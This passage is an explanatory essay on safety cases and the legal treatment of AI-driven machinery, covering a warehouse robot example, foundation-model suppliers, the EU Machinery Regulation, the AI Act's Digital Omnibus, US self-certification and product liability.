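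Software can monitor assumptions in the same way. Researchers writing for KAN describe program modules that build parts of the safety case into the running system. In the warehouse, a light sensor could report that the aisle lamps have failed, which means the safety case's branch on the detector no longer applies. But indicators only help with claims and assumptions that somebody has written down. If the safety case omits the risk of the robot putting solvent drums near heaters, nobody will measure how often it does so.

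### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification that people who must show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather analysts look for ways the system could be unsafe.

The best-known example is a British military aircraft, a Nimrod that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but in his official review of 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed from the start that it was safe because the type had flown for decades. Their work became a paperwork exercise, and they missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

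Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases, in a shorter form and under the name "risk cases". Supporters also reply that engineers without a safety case are just as biased, but nobody can criticise their reasoning because it isn't written down. In the person detector example, a reader who sees "3,000 encounters without a miss" in a test report may be satisfied, but one who sees the claim that depends on it is more likely to ask how many people took part.

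This reply is convincing only if someone seriously tries to refute the case. A manufacturer that writes its own counter-arguments can choose ones it can answer. It would be better to have outsiders write some of them, and to check how many led to a change in the robot. If 50 counter-arguments led to no changes, the design may be excellent, but more likely nobody tried very hard to refute the case.

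### The supplier of the foundation model

The robot's manufacturer is an integrator, a company that builds a product partly from other companies' components. It is responsible for the whole robot but may know little about the foundation model inside it. Mock and colleagues note that it is often unclear in practice where responsibility passes from one company to the next, even for a bought-in text recogniser. Foundation models are much more complex, which makes responsibility considerably harder to assign. Mock and colleagues also expect that suppliers, because of their market power, will show that their models are trustworthy only under pressure from regulation or the market. A robot maker with 50 employees, for example, could hardly make a supplier disclose its training data.

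Without the training data, the manufacturer can't tell whether it included the test pictures, which would make the results look too good. The manufacturer also doesn't know how often the model fails at this task, and the supplier may not know either. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the manufacturer may not know when it changes.

The car industry has long used components whose makers don't know which cars they will go into. ISO 26262 calls such a component a safety element out of context. The maker of a microcontroller, for instance, assumes safety requirements and conditions of use. It might assume that the car will reach a safe state within a set time after the chip reports a fault. The maker develops the chip to fit these assumptions and documents them. The carmaker then checks each assumption against the actual car. If one does not hold, somebody has to change the chip or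 the car, or show that the difference does no harm.

| | Microcontroller | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | A fixed list | An open-ended range of tasks |
| Failures | Failure rates for the hardware and a description of faults | Benchmark results and general weaknesses |
| Conditions of use | A safety manual | Terms that may exclude safety-critical use |
| Changes | A new version that the carmaker can refuse | Possibly an update without notice |

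The method works for the microcontroller because the carmaker can complete the safety argument that the chip maker began. Suppliers of foundation models often haven't started such an argument. Google's model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, for example, excludes safety-critical work, so a manufacturer can't rely on Google's evaluations to justify using the model for it.

The manufacturer can use its contract with the supplier to ask for three months' notice of every update, a list of known weaknesses and access for its own tests. But the supplier can't share what it doesn't know, such as how often the model misjudges whether a worker is holding a crate. A compensation clause settles who pays after an accident but does little to prevent one.

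If the manufacturer pins the model, meaning it keeps using one fixed version, updates will not make the test evidence outdated. However, that version's faults will also remain, and the supplier may stop offering it. If the supplier supports each version for 18 months and the robot runs for ten years, the manufacturer will need seven versions and have to switch six times. Running a copy of the model on the robot's own computer avoids these forced switches, if the licence permits it.

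Re-testing finds errors in situations that the tests cover. But if the supplier changes the model every month and a full test takes two months, the robot will always run on a version that nobody has finished testing. Re-testing therefore requires pinning. Even with pinning, it can't rule out very rare errors. None of these measures supplies the missing evidence, so the robot still needs the scanner and similar protection.

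### The Machinery Regulation

In the European Union, the robot falls under the Machinery Regulation (*Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery*, 2023). It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, a notice from the Swedish research institute RISE. Some accounts still give 14 January, which was the date before an official correction. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, a regulation applies in every member state without national laws to put it into effect.

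The Machinery Regulation sets out what a machine must achieve and leaves the technical solution open. For example, a machine must not drop what it is holding when the power fails. A spring that keeps a gripper closed would meet this requirement, and a mechanical lock might too.

Only the manufacturer is obliged to check that the robot conforms. For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the assessment itself, declares that the machine meets the requirements and attaches the CE marking. Its risk assessment must also cover software updates it already foresees. Anyone who later changes the machine in a way the manufacturer did not plan must assess it again if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk so that significant new protection becomes necessary. A warehouse owner who connects a different planning model to the robot could therefore take on the manufacturer's obligations.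 It is less clear who would take them on if the model's supplier made the change without telling anyone.

#### What counts as self-evolving?

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of machinery and components that an independent body has to assess. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The requirement also covers machines with such systems built in, but a machine doesn't need its own assessment just because it contains a component that an independent body has already assessed.

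It is uncertain whether this covers a person detector that finishes learning before the robot is sold. Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, thinks it does, and treats behaviour learned in training the same as behaviour learned in use. The recitals, the introductory passages that explain the law, partly support both readings. They justify the stricter procedure on the grounds that such systems are opaque and depend on data, which is also true of a detector with fixed parameters. But they exempt software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only carries out programmed functions. It is unclear whether this exempts a fixed detector, which can no longer learn but was never explicitly programmed how to recognise people.

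The broader reading fits the purpose better, since a badly trained detector is dangerous whether or not it continues to learn, but the narrower one fits the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving". Until a court or the European Commission settles which reading applies, a manufacturer that wants a network to stop the arm should plan for an independent assessment. The laser scanner doesn't fall into this category because it contains no AI.

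### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest product rules on high-risk AI systems, including requirements for data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. An AI system that is a machine, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the law requires an independent body to assess the product.

In July 2026, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) changed the definition of a safety component and the treatment of machinery. Under the new definition, an AI system is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for convenience, efficiency or automation don't count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

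The legal term "safety component" is broader than "safety function" in functional safety. The robot's planner isn't meant to protect anybody, but it could set an open drum of solvent beside a heater, so it may well be a safety component in law. It probably isn't high-risk, because it ensures no safety function and so doesn't by itself trigger an independent assessment. A detector that stops the arm would be high-risk under Intertek's reading. The law may treat the detector more strictly than the less predictable planner, which makes sense only if other safeguards protect against the planner's mistakes.

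The Omnibus also took machinery out of the part of the AI Act whose high-risk rules apply directly. The Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are laws it can adopt itself unless the Parliament or the Council objects. These acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

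| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to the listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules apply to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, and the Commission's new machinery requirements must apply by this date |

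The first date follows from *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), in which the law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the official journal published the text on 24 July and that it would take effect three days later.

#### Duplicate rules or a gap in protection?

Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, writes that disagreement over industrial AI nearly derailed the negotiations. The European Parliament wanted to exempt all the regulated product sectors, including toys and medical devices, arguing that they already had strict rules and that a second set would duplicate work and costs. The final deal exempted only machinery. The argument has some force for the warehouse robot, whose manufacturer would otherwise have had to show under two laws that it had addressed the same risk of a falling crate. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks,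 says the change was meant to avoid overlapping rules and inconsistent interpretations.

The European Trade Union Confederation takes the opposite view in an article for Social Europe. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague, so the emergency brake doesn't engage, and nobody can later find out why. The confederation fears that workers will have no equivalent protection until 2028 and that the Commission will weaken the rules when it transfers them. It also argues that the AI Act already had ways of avoiding duplicate work. The Omnibus's recitals support that last point by describing how manufacturers can include AI risks in their existing risk and quality management.

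The worry about the waiting time is only partly justified. The delay comes from the Omnibus, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for all regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Keeping machinery under those rules therefore wouldn't have protected the forklift driver any earlier. The Machinery Regulation also has some rules of its own for self-evolving control systems, including one on recording data about safety-related decisions.

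The move does create a different risk, because the high-risk rules will apply to lifts and medical devices but not to forklifts if the Commission misses its deadline. The Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by another two. If the Commission adopts the act in spring 2028, it could therefore meet the deadline and still leave manufacturers only a few months to adapt their designs.

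During the transition, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that their machines conform. The confederation replies that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't replace one. The confederation is right, and there is little in the Machinery Regulation for these standards to explain until the Commission adds the new requirements.

Two further gaps could remain after the transition: the meaning of "self-evolving" and the definition of a safety component. If the narrow reading of "self-evolving" prevails, a forklift's fixed detector won't need an independent assessment on that ground, so it probably won't be high-risk and the Commission's new requirements won't apply to it either. The definition of a safety component, which worries the confederation, is less of a problem, because a system that brakes for people is clearly meant to reduce risks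 to them.

The second gap concerns the suppliers of foundation models. For products still directly covered by the AI Act, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system has to agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. This duty no longer applies to machinery, and the delegated acts don't have to reflect it. The maker of a surgical robot could therefore have a legal claim to information that the maker of the warehouse robot has to negotiate for. The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models should still require suppliers to describe their models' capabilities and limits to companies that build on them, but these general descriptions won't include the warehouse robot's failure rate at packing table four.

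### Self-certification in the United States

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale. The agency can test vehicles afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls. This process allowed Waymo's school bus fault to reach the road and later led to a recall.

Most machine manufacturers in Europe also declare conformity themselves, but European rules require every manufacturer to assess all of a machine's hazards, including ones that no standard mentions. The American standards mainly cover specific equipment and tests, such as brakes, lights and crash protection, so a car can meet all of them and still drive past a stopped school bus. The agency can treat such behaviour as a defect and act on it, but usually only after it has occurred.

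Self-certification lets companies introduce improvements quickly, which matters if automated cars have fewer accidents. But the public discovers some faults on the road, and the authority needs enough staff and data to notice them.

### What following a standard proves

Following a standard is usually voluntary, and it proves less than many manufacturers hope. Under the Machinery Regulation, however, a machine that complies with a harmonised standard listed in the EU's official journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to show why.

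The presumption applies only to what the standard covers. If a listed standard covers the dependability of the scanner's control system, following it creates no legal presumption about the solvent drum beside the heater. A member state can also object that the standard falls short of the law. A manufacturer that doesn't follow the standard can still sell its robot if its technical documents show that it meets the requirements another way.

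Neither a technical report such as TR 5469 nor an unfinished draft creates a presumption, but an assessor or a court may still consider them as evidence of what careful engineers know. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones exist, and to consider the state of science and technology in order to limit their liability.

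### After an injury

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured worker has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. Complying with a voluntary standard helps the manufacturer argue that the robot was not defective, but doesn't rule out liability.

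The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect in a complicated product. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if the robot violated a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of injury. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may only have to show that a defect is likely. Manufacturers remain liable for defects that arise from updates under their control.

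The supplier of a defective foundation model can be liable alongside the robot's manufacturer, and the injured worker can claim the full amount from either. A contract between the two companies can divide the cost but can't take away the worker's claim. The supplier may not be liable if the defect is in the robot's design, for example because the manufacturer used a general-purpose model to stop the arm.

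The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property. It also covers the destruction of private data, but not of data used for professional purposes. A manufacturer could therefore be liable under the directive if its software agent deletes a family's photographs, but a company whose customer records are deleted has to rely on its contract or other national law.

Liability gives manufacturers a reason to look for counter-arguments to their safety claims, but also a reason not to write them down. If a manufacturer writes in the safety case that only 30 people took part in the kneeling tests and then does nothing about it, the injured worker's lawyer will quote that line. A manufacturer that never considered whether 30 people were enough has no such record to disclose. An assessor can counteract this by treating a safety case without any unresolved doubts as a warning sign and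 by asking for the list of test subjects.
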